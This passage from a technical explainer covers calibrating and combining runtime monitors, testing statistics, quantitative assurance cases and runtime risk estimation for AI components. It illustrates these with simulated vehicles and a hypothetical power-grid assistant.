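The formula also uses "or" when a system has spare parts. If a power line has two current sensors and the proof needs only one to work, the formula joins the assumptions about the two sensors with "or". Engineers can use the rules of probability to rewrite such a formula until it contains only single assumptions and groups joined by "and". They then still need to estimate the chance that every assumption in a group holds.

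### Calibrating each monitor

Next, engineers build a monitor for each assumption. A monitor M uses the measurements so far to estimate the probability that assumption A holds. Suppose engineers check one of the grid assistant's monitors against 1,000 past situations in which they later found out whether the assumption had held.

| Monitor's confidence | Situations | Assumption held | Overstatement |
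|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 425 (85%) | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 240 (80%) | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, in either direction:

ECE = E[ |P(A | M) − M| ]

Here it is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.085.

Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap at any confidence level p:

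MCE = max over p of |P(A | M = p) − p|

The largest gap here is 0.20, at a confidence of 0.6, where the monitor is too pessimistic.

Conservative calibration error (CCE) counts only overstatement:

CCE = max over p of [p − P(A | M = p)]

Here the CCE is 0.05, at a confidence of 0.9. A monitor with a CCE of zero or less never overstates the probability. Ruchkin and colleagues introduced this measure because a missed alarm is unsafe, unlike a false alarm.

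CoCo corrects each monitor with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts the monitor's raw outputs into better-calibrated ones. The setting λ controls how heavily the fitting penalises overconfidence. A value of 0.5 penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally, and higher values make the monitor more cautious. Each monitor can have its own calibration data, so separate teams can develop different monitors.

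### Five ways to combine the monitors

Ruchkin and colleagues propose five functions for assumptions that must all hold. The table gives the version for two monitors.

| Function | Rule | Data needed | Result for 0.9 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | M₁M₂ | Calibration data for each monitor separately | 0.72 |
| Weighted average | w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ | The same, plus the variance of each monitor's output | 0.85 with equal weights |
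| Power product | (M₁M₂)² | Same as the product | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression | 1 / (1 + exp(−w₀ − w₁M₁ − w₂M₂)) | Records of both monitors at the same moments, and whether both assumptions held | Depends on the fitted weights |
| Sequential Bayes | Last confidence × P(M₁, M₂ given that both hold) / P(M₁, M₂) | Same as logistic regression | Depends on the records |

The product is exact if the assumptions are independent and both monitors are perfectly calibrated. The weighted average gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less. Averaging makes sense when both monitors estimate the same thing, but it can hide a failed assumption, just as an average of subclaims can hide a weak one.

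The power product is a cautious version of the product. It multiplies the two monitors' outputs to get x, then reports x². Each output must be at least x, so if both monitors are perfect, the chance that both assumptions hold is at least x² under the independence conditions that Ruchkin and colleagues assume. This lower bound is about 0.90 when the product is 0.95, but only 0.25 when the product is 0.5.

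Logistic regression and sequential Bayes learn from data how the monitors behave together, so they can account for dependence between monitors, but using these methods means the teams can no longer work separately.

### When the combined figure tracks safety

The monitors estimate whether the assumptions hold, and a system can stay safe even when they don't. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the combined figure still tracks the true chance of safety if three quantities are small:

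ECE for safety ≤ r₁ + r₂ + c

Here r₁ is an upper bound on how often the real system is safe when it behaves in a way the model does not include, and r₂ is an upper bound on how often the model is safe when an assumption fails. c is the ECE of the combined figure as an estimate of whether the assumptions hold. If r₁, r₂ and c were 0.02, 0.05 and 0.14, the combined figure would differ from the true chance of safety by at most 0.21 on average.

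For the product of two monitors with maximum calibration errors e₁ and e₂, they also derive a limit on c:

c ≤ max[4e₁e₂, √(Var(M₁) × Var(M₂)) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂]

If both errors are 0.05 and both variances are 0.04, this gives about 0.14. The proof covers only two assumptions and needs three conditions. First, the assumptions must be independent once the combined figure is known. Second, the combined figure must add no information about either assumption beyond what that assumption's monitor gives. Third, neither monitor's output may become more variable once the combined figure is known. Ruchkin and colleagues found that the first condition held approximately in their experiments and the third always held.

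Avoiding overconfidence requires only that the proof is correct and that the combined figure doesn't overstate the chance that the assumptions hold. The figure then doesn't overstate the chance of safety either, and the values of r₁ and r₂ affect only how often the system raises false alarms.

### The mountain car and the underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues ran two experiments, both in simulation. Neither involved operating infrastructure.

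The mountain car is a standard exercise for learning algorithms, in which a weak car must first back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The car counted as safe if it reached the top within 110 steps. The proof covered certain combinations of starting position and sensor error and assumed the gentler of two possible hills. Ruchkin and colleagues picked a hill at random for each of 2,002 runs and collected 196,449 samples.

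The underwater vehicle followed a pipeline in a more detailed simulator. The vehicle counted as safe if it would stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. Each run began with the vehicle 12 to 22 metres away and heading towards the pipeline, so it had to turn sharply. In about a third of runs, a fin got stuck and limited the turn, which violated the assumption about how the vehicle moves. The 194 runs produced 3,880 samples.

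Each experiment used a state monitor and a model monitor. The state monitor estimated whether the system was in (or had started from) a state the proof covered, and the model monitor tested whether recent measurements fitted the model. Ruchkin and colleagues tuned the monitors on a random half of the data, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. The baselines were each monitor used alone. AUC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen safe case gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All figures are for predicting safety, with λ set to 0.5.

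| | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Car: AUC | Vehicle: ECE | Vehicle: CCE | Vehicle: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.796 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.417 | 0.807 |
| Power product | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.784 | 0.239 | −0.044 | 0.821 |
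| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.829 |
| Sequential Bayes | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.220 | 0.917 |

Every combination separated safe cases from unsafe ones better than either monitor alone. Calibration results were more mixed. In six of the ten cases, the combination had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than both single monitors. (The paper's text says that most had a higher one, which appears to be a mistake.) The product roughly halved the error for the mountain car. For the underwater vehicle, it reduced the error only from 0.111 to 0.107, far less than the variation between repetitions. Sequential Bayes was the best at separating safe from unsafe cases for the underwater vehicle, but it had the worst calibration of all for the mountain car, possibly because it treats each new reading as independent evidence although consecutive readings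 are nearly the same.

The mathematical guarantee contributed little here because its limits were far above the measured values. With the mountain car monitors' measured maximum errors, 0.157 and 0.322, the formula gives a limit on c of at least 0.53, while the measured value was 0.087. For the underwater vehicle, the limit is at least 0.86 and the measured value was 0.109. The case for CoCo therefore depends on the experiments, which have their own weaknesses. Samples from the same run resemble one another, so 3,880 samples from 194 runs contain much less information than 3,880 separate trials would. Ruchkin and colleagues also didn't compare CoCo with a single model trained to predict safety directly.

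Raising λ to 0.8 lowered the CCE of logistic regression and the weighted average in both experiments, but the product and the power product responded only in the underwater one. There, the product's CCE fell from 0.184 to −0.08, but its ECE rose from 0.107 to 0.310 because it now understated safety. For the mountain car, the product's CCE fell only from 0.180 to 0.176. The model monitor had become more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was 90% or more, which is when an operator would rely on it most. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the confidence as an early warning and leaving the final judgement about safety to something else.

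The method would also be hard to scale to a grid. The mountain car has two state variables, position and velocity, whereas a transmission network has thousands. No published proof covers an assistant built on a large language model. CoCo would better suit a small controller, such as one that sets the charging rate of a single battery.

### Monitors that fail together

The two monitors used the same measurements in both experiments, but neither experiment included a sensor failure. Suppose two of the grid assistant's monitors each report 0.95, and each is right about its own assumption 95% of the time. The chance that the guarantee holds depends on how often they are wrong at the same time and on how the formula joins the assumptions.

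| | Failures independent | Failures always coincide | Failures never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions must hold | 0.9025 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| One is enough | 0.9975 | 0.95 | 1 |

When two assumptions must both hold, treating them as independent is conservative if they share a cause of failure. If each holds with probability 0.95 and they always fail together, the probability that both hold is 0.95, higher than the 0.9025 given by multiplying. Ruchkin and colleagues write instead that assuming independence is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. Their warning is right for backup equipment, where only one component has to work. If two current sensors each have a 5% chance of failing, and fail only when their shared power supply does, the chance of losing both is 5%, which is 20 times the 0.25% that independence would give.

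The product can still be too high if a shared sensor fails more often in service than in the calibration data. Suppose that every failure in that data came from one sensor freezing, and that freezes become three times as common. The true chance that both assumptions hold drops to 0.85. Both monitors still read the frozen sensor and report 0.95, so the product stays at 0.9025.

*Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (2026) measured the effect of hidden dependence between two modules in robot navigation. Each module's uncertainty estimates were correct in every test, and only the correlation between the modules' errors changed. With no correlation, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the risk estimates was 0.001 and the robot had 8.7 collisions per 10,000 trials. With a correlation of +0.9, ECE rose to 0.039 and collisions to 39.7. A correlation of −0.9 gave an even larger ECE, 0.073,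 but the robot was too cautious.

Modelling the correlation restored calibration, to about 95% coverage at both extremes, but required data from the two modules running together. A worst-case limit needed no such data and remained safe under positive correlation. Under negative correlation, it was so conservative that the robot stopped for an average of 14 steps. For chains of AI agents, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses data from agents running together to narrow the worst-case (Fréchet) bounds.

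Ruchkin and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in their position paper. A blurry sonar image can make the underwater vehicle's detector miss an obstacle, report a false one and misjudge a distance at the same time, so they proposed one probabilistic model for all the assumptions that depend on the same component. For the grid assistant, that would mean a single monitor for all the assumptions that depend on one current sensor. Engineers would still have to identify dependencies between components, such as a shared clock or power supply.

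### Behaviour missing from the model

A safe behaviour that the model omits can cause a false alarm. In the experiments, the mountain car was still safe in 18% of cases where an assumption failed, and the underwater vehicle in 6%. Even perfect monitors would have reported low confidence in those cases. The share of safe cases could be much larger on a grid. If engineers had verified the assistant with only one line out of service, every double outage would violate an assumption, even though many double outages are harmless. Operators might then learn to ignore the alarm.

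Omitting an unsafe behaviour is more dangerous. The proof for the underwater vehicle did not cover a stuck fin, so safety depended on the model monitor detecting that the vehicle was turning too slowly. This monitor was the weaker of the two in both experiments. In the underwater experiment, its AUC for its own assumption was 0.676, compared with 0.829 for the state monitor. It also cannot detect departures that don't affect the measurements before the harm occurs.

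Monitoring assumptions cannot help if the safety property is incomplete. If engineers proved that the grid assistant never overloads a line but did not consider voltage, every assumption could hold while the voltage collapsed.

### Conditions outside the calibration data

Calibration describes how a monitor performed on past data, and it can fail when conditions change. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) predicts the safety of small vehicles and a balancing pole directly from camera images, without a verified model. One part of the system classifies the situation in an image as safe or unsafe. For a simulated racing car, it misclassified 0.42% of unsafe situations as safe on normal images and 52.78% on images that differed strongly from its training data.

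Adapting the network to each new, unlabelled image reduced this rate to 7.07%. The same correction helped much less with the balancing pole, where the rate fell from 21.51% to 16.72%. The unusual images were distorted forecasts from the system's own prediction model, so the experiment did not test new surroundings or weather.

Mao and colleagues also added error margins to their predicted chances of safety, using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a margin from past errors. For the racing car, margins meant to contain the true error 95% of the time did so 96% of the time. The method's guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Li and colleagues give this as an example of an assumption whose failure makes a monitor's confidence untrustworthy.

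Operators can test whether a system's error rate is still within its promised limit. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that runs continuously, signals when the error rate exceeds the limit and controls the rate of false alarms. The test needs few assumptions about how conditions have changed. But it has to accumulate evidence before it can respond, so it suits common errors better than failures expected once in a million demands.

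*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes experiments with three kinds of monitor on a vision system for landing aircraft. The first checked the operating domain, the second looked for images unlike the training data, and the third looked for cases the model was likely to get wrong. Together they reduced danger by almost the sum of their separate effects, but each one also made the system unavailable more often. The third monitor did well in the first experiment but poorly on corrupted images. It works best after the second monitor has filtered out unfamiliar images.

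### Checks that need no probabilities

For some assumptions and limits, engineers can replace the probability with a direct check. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses ModelPlex to derive runtime checks from the verified model. Each check compares the system's values before and after a control step and shows the operator whether the change is consistent with the model. The checks work without access to the neural network's internals. They need no calibration, but a faulty sensor can still lead to a wrong result.

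*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that repeats a small part of the proof at every step. It calculates which states the system could soon reach and checks that the proof still covers them. If the proof doesn't, a fail-safe takes over before the system leaves the verified region. Checking only these states takes less computation than repeating the whole proof.

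For the grid assistant, a direct check could establish whether a switching command stays within verified limits. The assumption that the current sensor is accurate to within 2% would still need a monitor that estimates a probability, because the true current is unknown.

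## Joining test results with evidence from operation

CoCo calculates confidence from live measurements and uses earlier data only to build and calibrate its monitors. Developers usually also have a failure rate from tests. Two methods combine test results with evidence from operation in one quantitative argument. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, calculate an upper limit on the failure rate before deployment and count runtime warnings in the system's favor. Erfan Asaadi, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai of the engineering company KBR build a model from test data and use it to recalculate a probability while an aircraft is moving.

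### What failure-free tests can establish

To claim with confidence C that a failure rate is below p, developers need n independent trials without a failure, where n is large enough to bring the chance of passing them all, (1 − p)^n, down to 1 − C:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 trials without a failure at 95% confidence, or 4,603 at 99%. If one trial fails, the 95% requirement rises to about 4,740 trials.

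The formula is valid only under certain conditions, which Söhnlein and Saglietti list in an article on software reliability. Tests must be chosen independently, running one test must not affect the result of another, and the mix of tests must match what the system will meet in operation. Three thousand readings from one hot afternoon would not count as 3,000 trials of the grid assistant, because they are nearly the same.

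A realistic mix of situations contains few emergencies. Suppose one in 10,000 situations where operators need a recommendation is an emergency. A sample of 2,995 situations then has a 74% chance of containing no emergency. An assistant that failed in every emergency and nowhere else would still meet the target, because its overall failure rate would be 1 in 10,000.

The grid company therefore needs a separate claim about emergencies, and 2,995 emergencies to support it. At five a year, collecting them would take 599 years. Fifty companies could collect them in 12 years, but their networks differ, and developers would probably have replaced the model by then. A simulator can produce any number of emergencies, but they have to resemble real ones, and the company can't count variations on one historical blackout as independent trials.

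Conventional engineering has the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* states that demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would take about 115,000 years of testing. Regulators can still certify aircraft because they have prior confidence that the system contains few or no critical faults. Suppose a faulty system would fail once in 1,000 demands on average. If regulators start out 90% confident that a system has no faults, 1,000 demands without a failure raise their confidence to 96%. If they start at 50%, the same result raises it only to 73%. Few people could claim high prior confidence that a learned model has no faults, because most such models make some errors in testing.

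The number of trials needed also depends on the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes calculating it with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average is likely to differ from its true value. For a failure-free test, this gives about 1.5 million trials to support the 1 in 1,000 claim, 500 times as many as the exact formula.

### Two criteria for acceptable risk

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) divide the claim that an AI component is safe enough into two subclaims: that the component meets a numerical failure target, and that developers have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

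Developers can derive the permitted failure rate from the principle of minimum endogenous mortality, under which a technology must not add noticeably to existing death rates. Or they can require a positive risk balance, meaning that the new system causes less harm than the people or equipment it replaces. They then work out how much of the permitted failure rate to allot to the AI component.

Both criteria are needed because a system can meet either one and fail the other. A component that misses one stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone can build at reasonable cost and still be too dangerous for a driverless car. A warning system that supplements a human operator might have a target so easy that its developers could meet it without making cheap improvements.

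The criteria also need different evidence. Careful training and debugging remove faults but do not measure how many are left, so they support only the claim about reasonable practicability. Evidence for the numerical claim comes from the specification, testing and operation.

### One limit for testing and operation

Kläs and colleagues consider a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. A safety violation occurs when the component misses a sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong. The target is at most 0.002 violations per stop sign, with 99.99% confidence.

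A violation can happen in two ways. Inside the operating domain, the component may fail without the runtime check noticing. Outside it, nobody has tested the component properly, so Kläs and colleagues assume that it always fails. The limit is

P(violation) ≤ f(1 − o)(1 − d) + o(1 − s)

- f is the upper confidence limit on the failure rate in tests.
- o is the probability of being outside the operating domain.
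- d is the share of failures inside the domain that the runtime check flags.
- s is the share of out-of-domain cases that the system detects.

The paper's formula uses (1 − o − d) instead of (1 − o)(1 − d), which makes the limit slightly too low. In this example the difference is less than one in a million.

Test-data quality affects f. If a proportion e of the test images have wrong labels, each wrong label could hide a failure, so Kläs and colleagues add e to the measured failure rate. The table shows how each added factor changes the permitted failure rate in tests.

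| Factor added | Highest permitted test failure rate |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 |
| 0.05% of use is outside the domain | 0.0015 |
| Runtime check flags at least 30% of failures | 0.0021 |
| System detects 49.5% of out-of-domain cases | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% of test labels are wrong | 0.0015 |

These rates are confidence limits, so the observed rates must be lower. A test on 100,000 images supports a rate of 0.002 only if the component misses fewer than 149 signs, although 0.002 of 100,000 is 200. The 30% is also cautious, because the runtime check flagged 85 of about 200 failures. The 49.5% is based on the assumptions that half of the out-of-domain cases come from driving abroad and that satellite positioning detects 99% of those.

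Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues treat wrong labels differently in their poster *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*. They add the label errors after giving credit for the runtime check, which lowers the last figure in the table from 0.0015 to about 0.0011. This version is more defensible because developers measured the check only on failures that the labels revealed, so they do not know how many of the failures hidden by wrong labels it would flag.

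Suppose the tests support a failure rate of 0.0010. With the poster's treatment of labels, the total is

0.00070 (unflagged failures) + 0.00025 (outside the domain) + 0.00100 (wrong labels) = 0.00195

This just meets the target. Half of the total comes from possible label errors, so halving those would help more than halving the model's failure rate.

The overall confidence is lower than 99.99%. The limits on f and d each have a 0.01% chance of being wrong, so adding those chances leaves 99.98% confidence in both. The values of o and s depend partly on expert judgement, which may be much less certain.

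For infrastructure, the chance that the grid is outside the tested domain could matter most. Suppose the grid assistant's target is 1 in 1,000 and the grid is outside the domain 1% of the time. Even if the assistant never failed inside the domain, the monitor would have to catch 90% of the cases outside it. More testing inside the domain would not change this requirement.

Kläs and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify such a figure for detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the domain. They recommend using these detectors but leaving them out of the calculation. Simple checks with measurable effects can be included. On a grid, one could be a check on the number of lines out of service.

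The formula counts every flagged failure as harmless, so a component that attached a warning to every output would score very well despite being useless. Developers therefore also need to limit false alarms.

### Uncertainty wrappers

The runtime check can be an uncertainty wrapper, software that surrounds a model and estimates how likely its current output is to be wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes three sources of uncertainty: how well the model fits, the quality of the input, and whether the system is within its intended scope. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups by quality, each with its own uncertainty estimate. For the grid assistant, the tree might use the age of the readings and the number of missing sensors. If developers set a threshold above which the wrapper warns, they can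 use the share of test failures it flags as d.

Sorting inputs into separate groups creates sudden jumps in estimated uncertainty. A reading 59 seconds old might get 2% uncertainty and one 61 seconds old 8%. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives. All five softened the jumps but were harder to interpret and needed more computation, and their effects on the quality of the estimates were mixed.

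*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) evaluates wrappers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

Variance depends only on the model's error rate. Resolution measures how well the wrapper separates easy cases from hard ones, and unreliability measures poor calibration. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, a wrapper that always reports 10% scores 0.09. If it correctly reports 2% for half the inputs and 18% for the other half, the score improves to 0.0836. The evaluation also measures separately how much of the unreliability comes from overconfidence.

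Later work has mostly developed parts of the Fraunhofer argument. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies a wrapper to flow cytometry, a laboratory technique for analysing cells. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023) presents tools for producing evidence about test data in Python notebooks. Kläs and colleagues planned to try the full argument on several real applications, but no such trial in infrastructure appears to have been published.

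### A live estimate for a taxiing aircraft

The Fraunhofer limit is an average over future use. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) instead estimates the probability that a system is meeting a requirement at a particular moment, which it calls an assurance measure.

Their system steers an unmanned aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a conventional controller steers. The aircraft must stay within 2 metres of the centreline. The assurance measure is the probability that its true position, which the system cannot observe directly, is within that distance.

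Asaadi and colleagues calculate it with a dynamic Bayesian network, which links uncertain quantities at one moment to those at the next. They built it from about 37,000 images from a flight simulator, where they knew the true position. At each step, the network:

1. starts with the previous probabilities for the aircraft's position
2. uses the last distance and heading estimates to predict how the controller will have moved it
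3. updates the prediction with the position that the new camera image suggests, relying less on the image if a monitor finds it unlike the training data
4. adds up the probabilities of all positions within 2 metres

The network can also predict about two seconds ahead by repeating the prediction step without new images. Asaadi and colleagues based that period on how quickly the aircraft could leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre line.

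The claim no longer holds if the probability that the aircraft is 2 metres or more from the centreline reaches 30%. The system combines the assurance measure with a simple model of the chance of leaving the runway, and commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop. In one test scenario, the network was about 95% confident that the aircraft was within the limit.

The 30% threshold came from engineering judgement about safety and needless stops. It minimises expected loss if a missed violation is about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm (0.7 / 0.3). If a missed overload on a grid were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1%.

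Asaadi and colleagues compared the network with the system's own distance estimates in simulated conditions that were new to both. The table shows how often each correctly classified the aircraft as inside or outside the limit.

| Training of the vision model | Test conditions | System: inside | System: outside | Network: inside | Network: outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Clear, 07:30 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
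| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Clear, 10:15 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Overcast, 07:30 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear weather only | Overcast, 12:15 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Clear weather only | Clear, 11:45 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The network helped most under overcast skies at 12:15, when it detected 99% of the violations and the system's own estimates detected only 1%. However, it also raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was inside the limit. In clear weather at 11:45, the network still missed a fifth of the violations. Asaadi and colleagues say they are cautiously optimistic and acknowledge that the validation was not exhaustive. The results cover only one threshold, so they do not show whether the aircraft is within 2 metres 95% of the time when the network gives that a 95% probability.

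### Updating the safety case after deployment

The assurance measure is part of a dynamic assurance case, which combines written arguments with numbers that change during operation. Asaadi and colleagues propose updating the numbers during a mission and the arguments between missions, because people need to read and accept the arguments.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, developed the updates between missions to detect practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safety measures because nothing has gone wrong. In their illustrative example, a safeguard disconnects the aircraft's vision system when that system becomes unreliable. The safeguard works in 24 of 32 flight tests, so the starting estimate of the probability that it works is 0.75. Operators then allow the safeguard to act later, and it fails in 4 of the next 10 taxi operations.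 Adding the counts lowers the estimate to (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.714.

Denney and Pai also raise the estimated chance of obscured runway markings from 5% to 6.7%. This increases the probability of leaving the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, about 1.49 times the approved level, but the official risk category stays "low". When operators relax emergency braking as well, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

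The example overstates the safeguard's reliability by counting the six operations without a failure as successes. If obscured markings triggered the safeguard only four times, as the example assumes, it failed every time it was needed, and the estimate should fall to 24 / 36, or 0.667.

Simple counting also responds slowly to new evidence when there is a lot of test data. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give the example of a road-cone detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in tests. Ten misses in a row would lower a standard Bayesian estimate only from 95.6% to 95.2%. They therefore use a rule that raises confidence gradually while a safety indicator stays within its limit and lowers it immediately after a violation. They deliberately depart from Bayesian updating, so the resulting confidence value is harder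 to interpret as a failure rate or check for calibration.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) connects runtime estimates more closely to operating conditions by combining environmental conditions with uncertainty about the data and model in a Bayesian network for automated parking. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a framework that covers design, operation and later changes, but works out only the design stage.

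*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps separate evidence for each situation. Suppose the grid assistant fails 0.1% of the time in ordinary conditions and 20% of the time during double outages, which make up 1% of its use. The overall failure rate is only 0.3%, which hides the high rate during double outages. CUBICS divides the operating domain by conditions such as weather and lighting, updates a failure estimate for each combination, and weights the estimates by how often each combination occurs. When it is unclear which situation the system is in, CUBICS splits each new observation among the possibilities. Herd and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on an object detector for road images, but left combining several components to future work.

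Keeping the evidence separate shows where it is missing, but emergencies are still rare, so evidence about them accumulates slowly. CUBICS calculates uncertainty as W / (n + W), where n is the number of observations and W is usually 2 for a safe-or-unsafe claim. After the assistant handles five emergencies successfully, uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.29. By the failure-free formula, however, those five successes show only, with 95% confidence, that the assistant fails in fewer than 45% of emergencies.

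## Predicting risk while a system runs, in ReSonAte and CENTRY

Most of the figures so far describe how far to trust a system or a claim about it, but operators also need to know how likely harm is in the next few minutes and how bad it would be. The ReSonAte and CENTRY frameworks estimate this while a system runs. As conditions change, ReSonAte recalculates the likelihood of hazards that engineers identified in advance. Engineers can inspect each step of the calculation, but it covers only the hazards they thought of. CENTRY infers hidden sources of risk from an AI system's behaviour, so it might pick up problems that nobody listed, though its estimates are much harder to check.

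### Risk from known hazards

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) begins with a bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers use to show how an accident could develop. The top event, at the centre, is the point at which people lose control of a hazard. Threats on the left can lead to the top event, which can lead to the consequences on the right. Prevention barriers can stop a threat from causing the top event, and recovery barriers can stop the top event from causing harm.

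Conventional bow-tie diagrams are mostly fixed drawings. Hartsell and colleagues add numbers that depend on the current state, which includes failed components, environmental conditions such as rain, and the outputs of runtime monitors. In each state, every threat has an expected frequency and every barrier has a probability of working. If b₁ to bₙ are the probabilities that the prevention barriers against one threat will work, then

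rate of top event from that threat = threat rate × (1 − b₁) × … × (1 − bₙ)

The software adds up the contributions of all threats and multiplies the total by the chance that every recovery barrier fails. This gives the hazard rate λ, and the probability of harm within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt). The software recalculates both when a monitor's output or the weather changes. This updates only the likelihood, since each event has a fixed severity class with a maximum acceptable rate. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the system can carry out a contingency plan such as stopping the vehicle.

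Hartsell and colleagues test how well a barrier works by running simulations that contain only one threat and counting the failures. If the barrier fails k times in n trials, they estimate its probability of working as 1 − (k + 1)/(n + 2). A barrier that works in all 18 trials therefore gets 0.95 rather than 1. The formula gives no margin of error. With 95% confidence, those 18 trials show only that the barrier fails less than about 15% of the time.

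A barrier may depend on many conditions at once. In their main experiment, one barrier depended on seven, and the six that were simple yes-or-no conditions already had 64 combinations. Hartsell and colleagues avoid testing every combination by estimating the effect of each condition separately. For m conditions, they use

P(works | all conditions) = P(works | condition 1) × … × P(works | condition m) / P(works)^(m − 1)

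This assumes that the conditions are independent, both in general and when the barrier works. Real data may contradict the assumption. For example, if a barrier works 90% of the time overall and 99% of the time under each of two favourable conditions, the formula gives 1.089, which cannot be a probability. Ruchkin and colleagues compare ReSonAte with CoCo's Bayesian method and note that it needs either data from monitors running together or strong independence assumptions.

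### Two afternoons on the grid

Suppose the top event for the grid assistant is an overloaded line, and the consequence is that protection equipment disconnects the line. An unsafe recommendation can cause an overload unless the operator rejects it. A sudden equipment failure can also cause one unless spare capacity absorbs the extra load. Once an overload begins, the operator may still relieve it before the line is disconnected. The figures in this example are invented.

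| | Ordinary afternoon | Heatwave with a line out |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendations per hour | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the operator rejects one | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Equipment failures per hour | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Chance that spare capacity absorbs one | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Chance that the operator relieves an overload | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Overloads per hour | 0.004 | 0.07 |
| Disconnections per hour | 0.0002 | 0.021 |

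In the heatwave, the overload rate is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.07 per hour, and 30% of overloads lead to a disconnection. The chance of a disconnection in the next half hour is therefore about 1%, compared with 0.01% on an ordinary afternoon. No threat rate or failure probability rose more than sixfold, but together the increases made a disconnection about 100 times as likely.

A runtime monitor could have raised an alarm because a line was out. The hazard rate also lets the grid company compare responses. Switching off the assistant during the heatwave would remove the unsafe recommendations and cut the rate from 0.021 to 0.006 per hour, if operators chose equally well without it. The company could weigh that reduction against the loss of the assistant's advice, and could leave the assistant on during line outages when the hazard rate is low.

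The calculation assumes that barriers fail independently within each state. Here, the same tired operator judges the advice and relieves the overload, so those two barriers may fail together. If they did so as often as possible, the disconnection rate in the heatwave would be 0.036 per hour instead of 0.021.

When the state is uncertain, averaging too early can cause another error. Suppose the two columns in the table are equally likely. The average disconnection rate is then 0.0106 per hour. Hartsell and colleagues' printed equation for consequences multiplies the average overload rate by the average chance that recovery fails, which gives 0.0065. That is about 40% too low, because overloads are most common when recovery is most likely to fail. Calculating the disconnection rate for each state before averaging avoids the error. If the state is known, the error does not arise.

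### ReSonAte's simulated collisions

Hartsell and colleagues tested ReSonAte mainly on a simulated car driven by a neural network using cameras. The threats were pedestrians and other vehicles, the top event was approaching one of them at an unsafe speed, and the consequence was a collision. The network was the prevention barrier, and radar-based emergency braking was the recovery barrier. The researchers used 300 simulations to estimate how well the network handled other vehicles, and assumed it handled pedestrians equally well.

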